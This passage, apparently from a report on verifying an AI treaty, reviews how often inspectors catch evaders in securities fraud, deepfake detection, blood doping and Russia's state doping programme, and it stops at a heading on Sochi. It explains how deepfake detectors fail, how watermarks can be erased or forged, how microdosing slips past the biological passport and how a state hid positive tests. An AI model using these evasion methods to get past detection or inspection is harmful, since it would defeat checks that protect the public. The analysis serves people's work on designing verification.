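These shares describe only the frauds that somebody caught. To estimate the rest, Dyck and colleagues used Andersen's collapse as a natural experiment. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American listed companies in 2001. After Enron, all of them had to find a new auditor, and journalists, short sellers and the new auditors had strong reasons to search their books for fraud. The researchers counted only frauds that had begun before the Enron scandal, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.

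The reasoning assumes that Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies. If investigators then expose fraud at 3% of Andersen's former clients and at 1% of other companies, normal scrutiny catches at most a third of frauds. The true share could be lower, because even the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients may have missed some.

The best estimate of the share of frauds detected was about one-third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It varied with the definition of fraud, from 29% for frauds that auditors revealed to 52% for cases that led to official enforcement. Dyck and colleagues combine the estimate with the number of known cases and conclude that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

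This is a rough figure. The cases are allegations, and the companies settled nearly all of them without a verdict. The comparison would overstate how much fraud normally stays hidden if lawyers were quicker to sue former Andersen clients on thin evidence, and understate it if the extra scrutiny missed a lot of fraud. The data are also more than 20 years old.

In the experiment, auditors revealed fraud about 3.4 times as often at Andersen's former clients as elsewhere. Much of the difference may be due to suspicion and outside pressure rather than the change of auditor. The result is still somewhat encouraging for inspectors, because it suggests that ordinary audits miss a lot of fraud that auditors could find.

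Counting the hidden cases also lowers the share of fraud that whistleblowers expose. The two studies by Dyck, Morse and Zingales cover similar companies in nearly the same years, so their results can be roughly combined. Out of 300 frauds, about 100 come to light. If employees, the largest single source in the table, expose 17% of those, they expose 17 of the 300, or about 6%.

Auditors would get an even lower figure, about 3%, but the sample leaves out the frauds they prevent. When an auditor spots a false number in a draft and makes the company correct it, no fraud reaches the public and no lawsuit follows. The sample also omits executives who never attempted fraud because they expected the auditor to notice. Frauds stopped early by an employee's warning are missing too, but auditors probably prevent more because they see every set of accounts before publication. A list of exposed treaty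 violations would have the same gap, making routine inspections look less useful than they were.

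## Deepfake detectors and generators they have not seen

A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered by AI to pass for real. Fraudsters can now fake a whole video call. One finance worker paid out $25 million after a call with a deepfake of the company's finance chief, a case that Müller and Choong (2026) cite in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*.

Malware detectors lose accuracy as malware changes. Deepfake detectors lose it more abruptly, because a single new generator can defeat them, even if its developers only wanted better pictures and never thought about detection.

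### What a detector learns

A deepfake detector learns whatever differences separate the real examples in its training data from the fake ones. Many of these differences are traces left by the generator. A typical image generator makes a small, coarse picture and enlarges it in steps, which can leave faint, regularly spaced patterns that people don't see but software can measure. In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) explain that older image generators, newer diffusion models (which gradually refine random noise into a picture) and face-swapping tools each leave a different statistical fingerprint. A detector that has learned one fingerprint may miss the others.

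Compressing audio to MP3 removes fine detail that listeners barely notice but some detectors rely on. When Sharma and Wang (2026), in *VoxENES 2026*, converted fake speech to MP3, the accuracy of the best of their eight voice detectors fell to little better than chance. The same detector became more accurate when they added hiss, but they added it only to the fakes, so the detector may have been responding to the hiss itself.

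Detectors can also fail when the subject of the fake changes. Many video detectors look for altered faces, so they have little to detect when a real politician is shown in front of an invented crowd. Detectors also learn accidental patterns in their training data. If most of the fake recordings begin with a short silence, a detector may learn to flag silence.

Researchers usually score detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

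### The 2020 challenge

*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes a public contest that Facebook ran to find the best detector of face-swapped videos. The company filmed 3,426 paid actors and released about 119,000 short training clips, 100,000 of them fake. More than 2,100 teams took part. The organisers then tested the entries on 10,000 clips the teams had never seen, half of them made with the actors and half found on the internet. The best entries did very well on the clips of actors, but the highest AUC on the internet videos was only 0.734.

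On internet videos, the winning entry could not catch most fakes without also flagging many real videos. With the threshold set to catch 10% of the fakes, 98% of the videos it flagged were fake. With the threshold set to catch 90%, only 54% were, which is barely better than flagging every video, since about half of the test clips were fake. Dolhansky and colleagues add that fewer than one video in a million on a real platform may be a deepfake. At that base rate, even the first threshold would produce about 20,000 false flags for each correct one.

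### Fakes from real circulation

Facebook had chosen the methods used to make most of the contest's fakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead used media that people had come across in 2024 and suspected was fake. Some came from posts that X users had flagged, and the rest from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit site where journalists, and later the public, could submit suspicious items. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. Seven people labelled it by tracing items to their original sources and looking for signs of AI, such as lips out of step with the voice. They left out any items they couldn't classify.

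The table gives AUC. The first two columns show the free detector that did best on the new collection.

| | Free detector, on its original tests | Same detector, on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best free detector after extra training | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

On average, the free detectors' AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Chandra and colleagues then trained the free detectors further on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The extra training closed the gap with commercial detectors on video and almost closed it on audio, so the free detectors had mainly lacked suitable examples. Even the best commercial detectors were only 78% accurate on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images.

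Video detectors were also 31% less accurate on clips in which only some of the faces were fake. Even after extra training, audio detectors were 18% less accurate on clips with background music, which forgers often add.

These results probably understate how accurate detectors are on everyday material, because people submit what they can't judge for themselves. They also overstate the accuracy of commercial audio detectors, because when the labellers could not trace a recording, they called it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed that it was. Chandra and colleagues also estimate that trained analysts would be at least 90% accurate, because their labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of the items they checked twice. But two labellers can make the same mistake, so their agreement is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy.

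### Images, video and voice in 2026

Detectors do best on images. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest covering 42 generators, only 20 of which appeared in the official training data. The organisers also applied up to five distortions, such as blurring and compression, to half of the test images. The winning team, from China's Ant Group, reached an AUC of 0.997 on clean images and 0.972 on distorted ones. The ninth-placed team scored almost as well on clean images, at 0.995, but only 0.834 on distorted ones. The winners had trained on extra images from commercial generators, including relatives of some in the test, so their detector was well prepared.

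A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly if its maker sets the threshold badly. Deshmukh and colleagues ran 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images. Commercial products typically did best, but several detectors with high AUCs performed poorly at their default thresholds. The set is much too small for judging the false alarm rate of a detector that has to screen millions of images, because it contains only 21 real images and a single false alarm changes the measured rate by almost five percentage points.

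Detection is harder in video. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made 2,420 fake clips of people speaking in public, using seven recent generators, and added 271 real ones. They tested nine published detectors. The one that had done best on an older collection fell from an AUC of 0.943 there to 0.498 on the new clips, which is no better than guessing. The best detector on the new clips reached 0.697.

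All nine detectors were trained on a dataset published in 2019, so the results partly reflect old training data. Shykula and colleagues then retrained the best detector on clips from one new generator, HunyuanVideo. Its AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.968 on clips from Grok Imagine, a generator it had not been trained on, but stayed at about 0.70 on clips from Kling. Retraining on a different generator, LTX, lowered the average score. Training on new examples can therefore help a great deal, but it is hard to predict which new fakes it will help detect.

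BitMind, which sells deepfake detection, tries to keep up with new generators by running a permanent contest. Some participants earn rewards for making fakes and others for detecting them, and new generators enter the contest within hours. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026), who work for the company, tested successive versions of the detector on videos from generators that an older version had not trained on. The AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.936.

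BitMind's product also scored 0.822 on the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024, slightly above the best commercial detector in the original study. But BitMind tested a version from April 2026, while Chandra and colleagues tested versions from December 2024, so BitMind had 16 more months to learn about the fakes of 2024. At a false alarm rate of 1%, BitMind's product caught 24% of the fake videos. If one video in 1,000 were fake, about 2% of the videos it flagged would be fake.

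Results vary most for voices. Sharma and Wang tested eight detectors on English and Spanish speech from ten recent generators. They scored each by its equal error rate, which is the error rate when the threshold is set so that the share of fakes missed equals the share of real recordings wrongly flagged. Guessing gives 50%. The best detector had a rate of 29%, and four had rates of 47% or worse. None got below 41% on Seed-VC, which turns one person's speech into another person's voice.

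Broader training data also helps here. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes a detector that caught 87% of the fakes from Qwen3 TTS, a commercial speech generator, while a simpler baseline caught 40%. The test contained only fake speech, so it doesn't show how many real recordings either detector would mistake for fakes.

### People against software

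Software usually beats people when it has trained on similar fakes. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) cites earlier work in which detectors were 87.5% to 97.5% accurate and people were 63.3% accurate on the same clips. People can do better than software when the fakes are new to it but still imperfect. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports that 271 people shown silent clips had an average AUC of 0.931, higher than the detectors'. The generators dated from 2021 to 2024 and the detectors from 2018 to 2023.

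People do much worse against the best generators. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of fake faces and concludes that untrained people often score close to chance when the fakes are good. In the *DF26* study, student volunteers caught 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with about 70% to 75% of the fakes in two other collections. They correctly accepted 76% of the real clips. The clips were silent and lasted five seconds, so viewers had fewer clues than they would online.

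People and software also make different mistakes. When LTX animated the first frame of a real video, people called the result fake 25% of the time, about as often as they called real videos fake, so they apparently saw no difference. Three of the detectors had AUCs of around 0.8 on these clips. People caught 77% of the fakes made with Grok Imagine, while the best detector, before retraining, had an AUC of only 0.665. A reviewer who used both would catch some fakes that either alone would miss.

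For voices, Müller and Choong collected judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. The players were right 68.7% of the time, and the researchers' own detector was right 94.5%. The detector was trained partly on public data, and the test clips also came from public collections, so it may have had an advantage it would lack against a new generator.

People caught nearly the same share of fakes as in a similar study from 2021 (71.2%, down from 72.9%), but the share of real recordings they accepted as real fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The two studies used different recordings, which may explain part of the fall. Müller and Choong think people have become more suspicious of everything they hear. That suspicion helps anyone who wants to dismiss a genuine recording as a fake.

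### The theoretical limit

Better training data can't help a detector if fakes no longer differ from real content. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) formalized this idea as a theorem about AI-written text in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* The theorem depends on the total variation distance, TV, between AI text and human text. TV is the largest difference, across all sets of possible texts, between the share of AI texts that fall into a set and the share of human texts that do. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

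The bound follows in three steps:

1. At any threshold, a detector flags some set of texts. Its detection rate *d* can therefore exceed its false alarm rate *f* by at most TV.
2. The highest possible detection rate is *f* + TV, or 1 if that sum is greater than 1.
3. AUC equals the detection rate averaged over all false alarm rates from 0 to 1. Averaging the highest possible detection rate gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

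If the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human texts is 0.1, no detector can have an AUC above 0.595, and a detector with a 5% false alarm rate can catch at most 15% of AI texts. An AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55.

The theorem applies to every possible detector, and its proof is not specific to text. But it assumes that the detector judges one item at a time and that the generator adds no deliberate mark. It also leaves open how close real generators have come to a TV of 0. Retraining raised the AUC on Grok Imagine to 0.968, so the failures on *DF26* were mostly due to traces that the detector had not learned to look for, rather than to this limit.

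Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector often has many samples from the same source. If the two kinds of text differ at all, the TV between collections of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. The detector that flags 15% of AI texts and 5% of human ones would flag about 15 of 100 independent texts from an AI account and about 5 of 100 from a human account. A rule that flags any account with at least 10 flagged texts would catch 94% of AI accounts and wrongly flag about 3% of human ones.

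According to a survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), the reply also extends to samples that depend on one another. This matters because posts from one account often resemble each other, and each new post then adds less information. The bigger difficulty is knowing that the samples share a source, since a spammer can spread 100 texts over 100 accounts. A forger may need only one convincing video, but an evader who has to keep up an activity for months gives a detector many chances.

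### Proving what is real

Instead of looking for traces of fakery, producers can attach evidence of where a file came from. The main standard for this is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. It works roughly like this:

1. A camera or editing program records how and when it made the file.
2. It computes a short digital fingerprint of the content and signs the fingerprint and the record with a secret key, much as DKIM does for email.
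3. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has changed the content since.

Better generators don't make signatures less reliable, but a valid signature proves only that a particular device or program signed the file. Someone could point a signing camera at a screen showing a deepfake, or steal a signing key. Signatures are also easy to remove, for example by taking a screenshot. A missing signature means little while most real photographs don't have one. It would mean more where signing is compulsory, so an inspectorate worried about forged evidence could require cameras that sign their images.

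A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. Google's image generators use SynthID to add one as they produce an image. A text generator can use a secret key to favour certain words slightly. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured words and find more of them than expected. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that a watermark can get around their bound, because it deliberately increases the distance between AI text and human text.

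Watermarks need cooperation from whoever runs the generator. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that both watermarks and signed records depend on voluntary adoption, and that neither helps with the huge amount of unmarked material already in circulation. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without a watermark. Rewording a text also weakens its watermark, and the 2026 image contest included watermark-erasing attacks among its distortions. Someone who learns to copy a watermark could add it to a real photograph and so discredit the photograph.

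### Labelling laws in China and the EU

Since September 2025, China has required AI services to add a hidden label to a file's metadata and, where content could mislead people, a label that people can see or hear. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label. If the label is missing but the platform finds other signs of AI, it must mark the post as suspected AI content.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of generators to add machine-readable marks to their output. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it, with lighter duties for art and satire. The act set August 2026 as the start date for both duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks.

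Labelling laws work best on companies with something to lose by breaking them. A fraudster running an open model at home will not label the fakes it produces, so platforms that have to find unlabelled fakes still need detectors that work on unfamiliar generators.

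## Blood doping and the Athlete Biological Passport

Blood doping means increasing the number of red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. It mainly helps in endurance sports such as cycling and distance running. Athletes do it with transfusions, often of their own stored blood, or with EPO, a hormone that makes the body produce more red cells. Artificial EPO dates from the 1980s and is a normal treatment for anaemia.

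The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the rules, and sports federations and national agencies carry out most of the tests. They now keep a profile of each athlete, as banks do for each customer, but unlike banks they are rarely told about the cases they miss.

### Why direct tests miss most doping

A direct test checks for the drug itself, usually in urine. Since 2000, laboratories have had a direct test for EPO that relies on small physical differences between the artificial and natural hormones. To measure how well it works, Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*, gave 48 trained cyclists either EPO or a placebo for eight weeks. The laboratory did not know who had received which. Among samples that gave a reading, the standard urine test flagged 63.8% of those from riders on EPO, and an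 alternative method flagged 58.6%. The standard test did best between two and six days after a dose and much worse outside that window.

Real testers don't know when an athlete took a dose. Suppose a drug is detectable for four days and an athlete takes it once in a 30-day month. A surprise test on a random day has a 4 in 30 (13%) chance of finding it. If the athlete knows the date of the test, the chance is close to zero. The benefit lasts much longer than the traces of the drug, because a red blood cell lives for about 120 days.

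Athletes know the dates of championships in advance, so tests there mostly catch careless dopers. Agencies also test without notice. Leading athletes must report where they will be for one hour every day, and three missed tests or filing failures within 12 months count as a violation. In France, 48% of the samples in 2025 came from outside competition, according to the *Activity Report* of AFLD, the French anti-doping agency. Transfusions of an athlete's own blood are even harder to detect directly, because they introduce no foreign drug.

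False alarms were a smaller problem. The standard urine test at first flagged seven placebo samples (4.3%), but all seven came back negative when the laboratory retested them. Another 17 samples showed no EPO, natural or artificial, and 14 came from riders on the drug. A blank result doesn't prove doping, but Heuberger and colleagues suggest agencies could use it to decide whom to test again.

### A personal range for each athlete

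In 1997 cycling's international federation began barring any man from racing if red cells made up more than 50% of his blood by volume. A rider with a natural level of 42% could dope substantially before reaching this limit, while a few clean riders were naturally close to it. Riders could also measure their own level with a small centrifuge, so they had full access to the test.

WADA introduced the Athlete Biological Passport in 2009 to look for the effects of doping instead of the drug. The passport tracks one athlete's blood values over months and years. Software uses Bayes' rule to work out the range in which the next value should fall. It starts from what is normal for athletes in general and gives more weight to the athlete's own results as they accumulate.

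Here is a simplified version with made-up figures. Haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen, averages 150 grams per litre (g/L) across athletes. The standard deviation is 10 between athletes and 5 between one athlete's tests. After *n* tests, the expected value is a weighted average of the athlete's own mean and the population mean, and the weight on the athlete's own mean is

*n* / (*n* + 5²/10²) = *n* / (*n* + 0.25)

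- Before the first test, the expected value is 150 and the 99% range is 121 to 179.
- After five tests that average 140, the athlete's own mean has a weight of 5/5.25, or 95%.
- The expected value is now 140.5 and the 99% range is 126 to 155.

A reading of 160 would have been unremarkable in the first test, but it is now well outside the range.

The software builds this range from the athlete's own blood samples, so if the athlete was already doping when the profile began, the doped values become part of what counts as normal. Heuberger and colleagues note a related problem with frequent sampling, which can make the range follow the values it is used to check.

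### The OFF-score and the experts

Haemoglobin alone is a crude marker, since dehydration also raises it. The passport therefore also uses the percentage of reticulocytes, which are newly made red cells. Saugy, Schmoutz and Botrè (2022), in *Altitude and Erythropoietin*, give the formula that combines the two:

OFF-score = haemoglobin in g/L − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage)

When an athlete stops taking EPO or receives a transfusion, the body has more red cells than it needs and makes fewer new ones. Haemoglobin stays high while reticulocytes become scarce, and both changes raise the score. Take an athlete who normally has a haemoglobin level of 150 and 1.0% reticulocytes:

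- Normal score: 150 − 60 × √1.0 = 90
- Score with haemoglobin at 165 and reticulocytes at 0.25%: 165 − 60 × √0.25 = 135

Haemoglobin has risen by only 10%, but the score has risen by half. While an athlete is taking EPO, the body makes more new red cells, which can lower the score. With haemoglobin at 155 and new cells at 2.25%, the score would be 65. An unusually low score can therefore be suspicious.

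When a profile contains an outlier, the agency removes the athlete's name and sends the profile to an expert. If the expert suspects doping, two more experts review it, and all three must agree before the agency opens a case based on the passport. The agency can also use a suspicious profile to decide when to give the athlete a direct test.

Experts are necessary because innocent causes can produce the same pattern as doping. Air at high altitude contains less oxygen, so the body makes more of its own EPO. In one study that Saugy and colleagues reviewed, 64% of 14 runners had abnormal passport values after 27 days at 2,800 metres. On average across the reviewed studies, artificial EPO increased haemoglobin concentration 1.7 times as much as altitude did, but the effects of very small doses were almost indistinguishable from those of altitude. An expert who knows that an athlete has just spent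 a month in the mountains can discount a high score, but a doper can also use such a trip as an excuse.

Exercise can distort the values too, so athletes must wait after exercising before they give a passport sample. WADA cut the wait from two hours to one in April 2026 (Sport Resolutions, 2026).

### Two trials with opposite results

Microdosing means keeping doses below what the detector flags. *Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO* (Ashenden, Gough and colleagues, 2011) tested the passport against microdosing by giving ten people small, repeated doses of EPO for up to 12 weeks. Their total haemoglobin rose by 10%, about as much as from reinfusing two bags of blood, yet the passport software flagged none of them while they were receiving the drug. Because the sample was small, there would have been a 5% chance of no flags even if the true detection rate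 had been 26%.

Heuberger and colleagues gave ordinary doses of EPO and got a very different result. Two staff members from an official passport unit each reviewed the profiles of 47 riders, 23 on EPO and 24 on a placebo. Each picked out 21 of the 23 riders on EPO, a detection rate of 91.3%. One flagged no riders on the placebo and the other flagged one, a false-positive rate of 4.2%.

That detection rate counts profiles rated "suspicious" as well as those rated "positive". The evaluators rated only 14 and 15 of the 23 profiles as positive (61% and 65%). The conditions also favoured detection. The researchers typically took blood every two weeks, knew when the injections took place, and had no reason to expect the riders to hide anything. A national agency samples much less often. AFLD, for example, collected 460 passport samples from all its athletes in 2025. Heuberger and colleagues expect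 the passport to be less sensitive in practice, because doses would be smaller and the timing less convenient.

Besides dose, the method of review may also help explain the gap between the trials. Ashenden and colleagues counted only what the software flagged, whereas Heuberger and colleagues had people judge whole profiles. A person can notice a suspicious pattern in a series of values even when each value is within the expected range. Even so, one rider on EPO had a profile so ordinary that both evaluators passed it.

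Heuberger and colleagues did not have WADA's software, so they built an approximation in a spreadsheet. Keeping the software private therefore gives only limited protection against cheats gaining access to the test. A laboratory that works for them can give them much more access, as Moscow's did.

Anti-doping scientists accept that microdosing is a weakness. Neil Robinson of the International Testing Agency, which runs testing for many sports, helped create the passport. In Commolet and Coureau's *Les micro-doses d'EPO et transfusions autologues passent entre les mailles* (2022), he acknowledges that the tests miss small doses of EPO and transfusions of an athlete's own blood.

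### Looking for changes in gene activity

Researchers hope to detect EPO use through gene expression, which is how actively cells use each gene. Laboratories can measure gene expression from RNA, the working copies of genes, in a blood sample. EPO changes the activity of many genes in blood, and some of these changes last longer than the traces that current tests look for.

Altitude is also a problem for tests that look for EPO use through gene expression. Obratov, Sutehall and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Transcriptomic Biomarkers for rHuEPO Detection*, checked whether 153 genes that earlier trials had linked to EPO also responded to altitude or exercise. Altitude affected 94 of them and exercise 34, with some overlap, leaving 50 that responded to neither.

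Those 50 genes are only candidates for a test, because no one has yet shown that they reveal microdosing in athletes who train hard and travel to altitude. Obratov and colleagues compared results from separate studies, which used different equipment and different thresholds for counting a gene as affected, so a gene that responds weakly to altitude could have ended up among the 50. The 153 genes came from three EPO studies, one of which reanalysed samples from another, so the three are not fully independent.

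Other recent work makes samples easier to collect. Thevis, Kuuranne and Geyer (2026) describe growing use of dried blood spots, a few drops of blood on a card, in *Annual Banned‐Substance Review 18th Edition*, which covers research published between October 2024 and September 2025. AFLD took 791 such samples in 2025, up from 104 the year before. Agencies also store samples and retest them when methods improve.

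### Asking athletes without exposing them

Tests can't show how many dopers they miss, so WADA set up a group of researchers to survey athletes. At the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, athletes answered two anonymous surveys in random order. Both surveys used facts about birthdays, which the researchers didn't know, to conceal each person's answer.

Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, describe the first method, which can be called the two-question survey:

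1. The athlete thinks of someone whose date of birth they know.
2. If that person was born on the 1st to the 10th of a month, the athlete answers a harmless question: was the person born between January and June?
3. Otherwise, the athlete answers the real question: have you knowingly used a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months?

Only the athlete knows which question the answer refers to. About one-third of athletes get the birthday question, and half of those should answer yes. If a share *p* of all athletes doped, the total share of yes answers should be

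1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × *p*

With 1,200 athletes, about 400 would get the birthday question and 200 of them would answer yes. If 549 athletes answered yes, the other 349 would come from the 800 who got the doping question, or 43.6% of that group. The estimate for Daegu was also 43.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39.4% to 47.9%. The New York Times revealed it in 2013, but no journal published it until 2017.

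The other method was a counting survey. Athletes read five statements, one about doping and four about birthdays, and reported only how many were true. To protect anyone for whom all five were true, the survey combined 0 and 5 into one answer. Each birthday statement is true for about half of people, so clean athletes should report an average of 2, and doping should raise the average. But the 1,203 athletes reported an average of about 1.8, which would imply a negative doping rate.

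### The dispute over the surveys

In *Hidden figures* (2022), Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues explained the low average by assuming that some athletes had ignored the instructions and picked a low number to look innocent. Using a model based on this assumption, they estimated that 31.9% of athletes had done so and that 21.2% had doped (95% confidence interval 9.7% to 32.7%). They noted that most similar surveys of elite athletes had produced estimates between 0% and 25%.

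Ulrich and colleagues replied that athletes had probably miscounted. The survey made them keep a running total in their heads, so they could easily have forgotten to count a true statement. With a model that allows for this, the same data give a doping rate of at least 36.7%. They also noted that most of the other surveys concerned national or regional events, where athletes may have less reason to dope.

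Their best evidence comes from a control question about vitamins and other supplements, which athletes had little reason to hide. At the 2011 Pan-Arab Games in Qatar, the counting survey, analyzed with Petróczi and colleagues' model, estimated that only 8.6% of athletes had used supplements. The two-question survey gave about 70%, which matches other research. The miscounting model gave 55%, still too low but much more believable.

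The miscounting model fits the Pan-Arab data better than Petróczi and colleagues' model does, but it fits the Daegu answers, which produced the disputed 21.2%, less well.

Careless answers could also have distorted the two-question survey, because people who answer at random say yes half the time, which pushes the estimate towards 50%. But if 21.2% of athletes had really doped, about 78% of all athletes would have had to answer at random to produce an estimate of 43.6%. The higher estimate is therefore probably closer to the truth, unless many clean athletes had some reason to say yes.

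Researchers can also estimate how common blood doping is by comparing a group's blood values with those expected from clean and doped athletes. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* (Chlebowska, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) cites one such study, which estimated that 18% of elite track and field athletes were blood doping at a major competition in 2011. If the total for all doping was only 21.2%, few athletes could have used steroids or other drugs without also blood doping, though both estimates are rough.

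### How few dopers test positive

Only about 0.5% of tests in Daegu were positive. Even the lower survey estimate is more than 40 times as high.

| Evidence from 2011 | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in Daegu | Positive results | about 0.5% |
| Blood values at a major competition | Blood doping only | 18% |
| Counting survey in Daegu | Any knowing doping in the past year | 21.2% |
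| Two-question survey in Daegu | Any knowing doping in the past year | 43.6% |

These figures show that testing at the event exposed very few of the athletes who had doped that year. The figures don't give a detection rate for the tests, because an athlete who doped in March might have had nothing left to detect in August.

The share of positive samples is still low, at 0.78% worldwide in 2024, according to WADA figures that AFLD reports. This figure covers all banned substances, and not every positive result is deliberate doping to win. Cannabinoids made up 22% of the substances that AFLD detected in 2025, and contaminated supplements can also cause positive results.

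Chlebowska and colleagues report 46 positives from 36,218 tests for EPO-type drugs in 2015 and 149 from 67,386 in 2024, a rise from 0.13% to 0.22%. Testers may have become better at detecting these drugs or at choosing whom to test, or more athletes may have been using them.

A flag is more likely to be correct when doping is common. If 15% of athletes doped and testers matched the 91.3% detection rate and 4.2% false alarm rate from the cyclists' trial, about 79% of flagged profiles would belong to dopers.

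### Whether smaller doses count as success

Defenders of the passport can argue that it works even when it catches nobody, because athletes who fear it have to keep doses small, which should limit their advantage over clean rivals. Saugy and colleagues offer some support for this, writing that athletes who had used normal to high doses quickly moved to lower ones after direct EPO tests and indirect methods such as the passport appeared.

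The passport is only partly responsible, since the direct test came nine years earlier. The smaller doses also still work. Participants in the trial by Ashenden and colleagues raised their haemoglobin by 10% without being flagged, and a much smaller advantage can decide an elite race. Smaller doses may be less dangerous because they thicken the blood less, but Chlebowska and colleagues consider the effect on the heart and blood vessels uncertain.

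There is also little sign that the passport persuaded many athletes to stop. The study that estimated the prevalence of blood doping at 18% in 2011 put it at 15% in 2013. An earlier study of 2,737 track and field athletes estimated an average of 14%, ranging from 1% to 48% between groups, mostly depending on nationality. The studies covered different athletes, so a moderate fall could have gone unnoticed. Ulrich and colleagues suggest repeating the two-question survey at a current championship, which would help to show whether doping has fallen.

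The passport therefore seems to have done more to limit how much athletes dope than how many of them do it. That is a modest achievement, and a similar limit on the size of violations would help an AI treaty only if training runs small enough to go undetected were also too small to be dangerous.

### AI and the choice of whom to test

Better targeting could improve results without a better laboratory test. In 2025 AFLD ordered 47 testing assignments on the basis of tips and other intelligence. They led to six positive results and five other violations, such as refusing a test. Across its whole programme, fewer than one sample in 100 was positive. (An assignment can include several samples, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.)

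AI could help agencies find suspicious patterns in blood values, competition results and travel records. WADA and national agencies were already using AI tools by October 2026, when a summit on Santorini discussed them. Euronews' *Using artificial intelligence to step up the fight against doping* (2026) mentions the danger that cheats will use such tools themselves. A doper with a good model of the passport could check a doping plan against it in advance, which would be a new form of test access.

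Agencies are also working out how they may use athletes' data. UKAD's *14 Anti-Doping Organisations gather in Lausanne to discuss data analytics and AI* describes a workshop where data governance and ethics were central topics. WADA has accepted Gallois and Joly's white paper, *Ethical, Legal and Social Implications of Implementing Artificial Intelligence Within Anti-Doping Strategies* (2025).

Training these systems will be difficult because most athletes who doped never tested positive. If engineers label everyone without a violation as clean, the software will learn to treat undetected microdosing as normal. Makers of malware detectors have the same problem, but they get far more corrected labels.

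WADA is also short of money. It approved a budget of $56.3 million in November 2026, while the United States owed it $11.4 million (Carveth, 2026, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*). The United States had not paid its dues since 2023, and WADA's risk committee now considers finances the agency's biggest risk.

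## Russia's state doping programme and the insiders who exposed it

From at least 2011 to 2015, Russia's sports ministry and its security service, the FSB, hid doping by Russian athletes from WADA. Of the contests people cite as evidence on an AI treaty, this one is the closest to a state deceiving inspectors. Samples must go to a WADA-accredited laboratory. Russia's national anti-doping agency was RUSADA, the country's only accredited laboratory was in Moscow, and the ministry controlled what the laboratory reported. A state that inspected its own data centres for an inspectorate would have the same opportunity to hide violations.

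### How the ministry chose which positives to report

In May 2016 WADA appointed the Canadian law professor Richard McLaren to investigate. *The Independent Person Report* (McLaren, 2016) describes how the Moscow laboratory handled urine samples:

1. The laboratory ran a first test. If it suggested a banned drug, staff stopped work and sent the bottle number to a contact at the ministry or at an organisation under it.
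2. Laboratories don't know whose urine they are testing, so the contact got the athlete's name from RUSADA.
3. The deputy sports minister, Yuri Nagornykh, asked coaches and officials about the athlete and then gave one of two orders, "save" or "quarantine".
4. After a "save" order, the laboratory entered a negative result in WADA's database and altered its own records to match. After a "quarantine" order, it finished the analysis as the rules required.

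McLaren found at least 643 positives that went through this system between 2012 and 2015, including 139 in athletics and 117 in weightlifting. The ministry tended to protect medal winners and promising athletes, but it had the laboratory report positives for 88% of the foreigners. Reporting some positives presumably helped the laboratory too, since one that never caught anybody would have looked odd.

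The ministry could not hide a positive test in another country, so the laboratory also screened athletes before they travelled, to check whether the drugs had left their bodies. Its director, Grigory Rodchenkov, designed a mixture of three steroids that the body would clear quickly. Men took it dissolved in whisky and women in vermouth, swishing it around their mouths and then spitting it out. Rodchenkov believed that laboratories of the time could detect the steroids for no more than five days.

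The Russian evaders had more complete access to the test than any others in these contests, because they ran an accredited testing laboratory. But they could check samples only against the methods then in use. According to *The Independent Person 2nd Report* (McLaren, 2016), 15 of the 78 athletes on the screening lists for the 2012 London Olympics won medals. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) later retested stored London samples with better methods, and by December 2016 ten of the 15 had lost their medals. Storing samples is valuable because evaders can't check them in advance against methods that haven't been developed yet.

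### The swaps at Sochi

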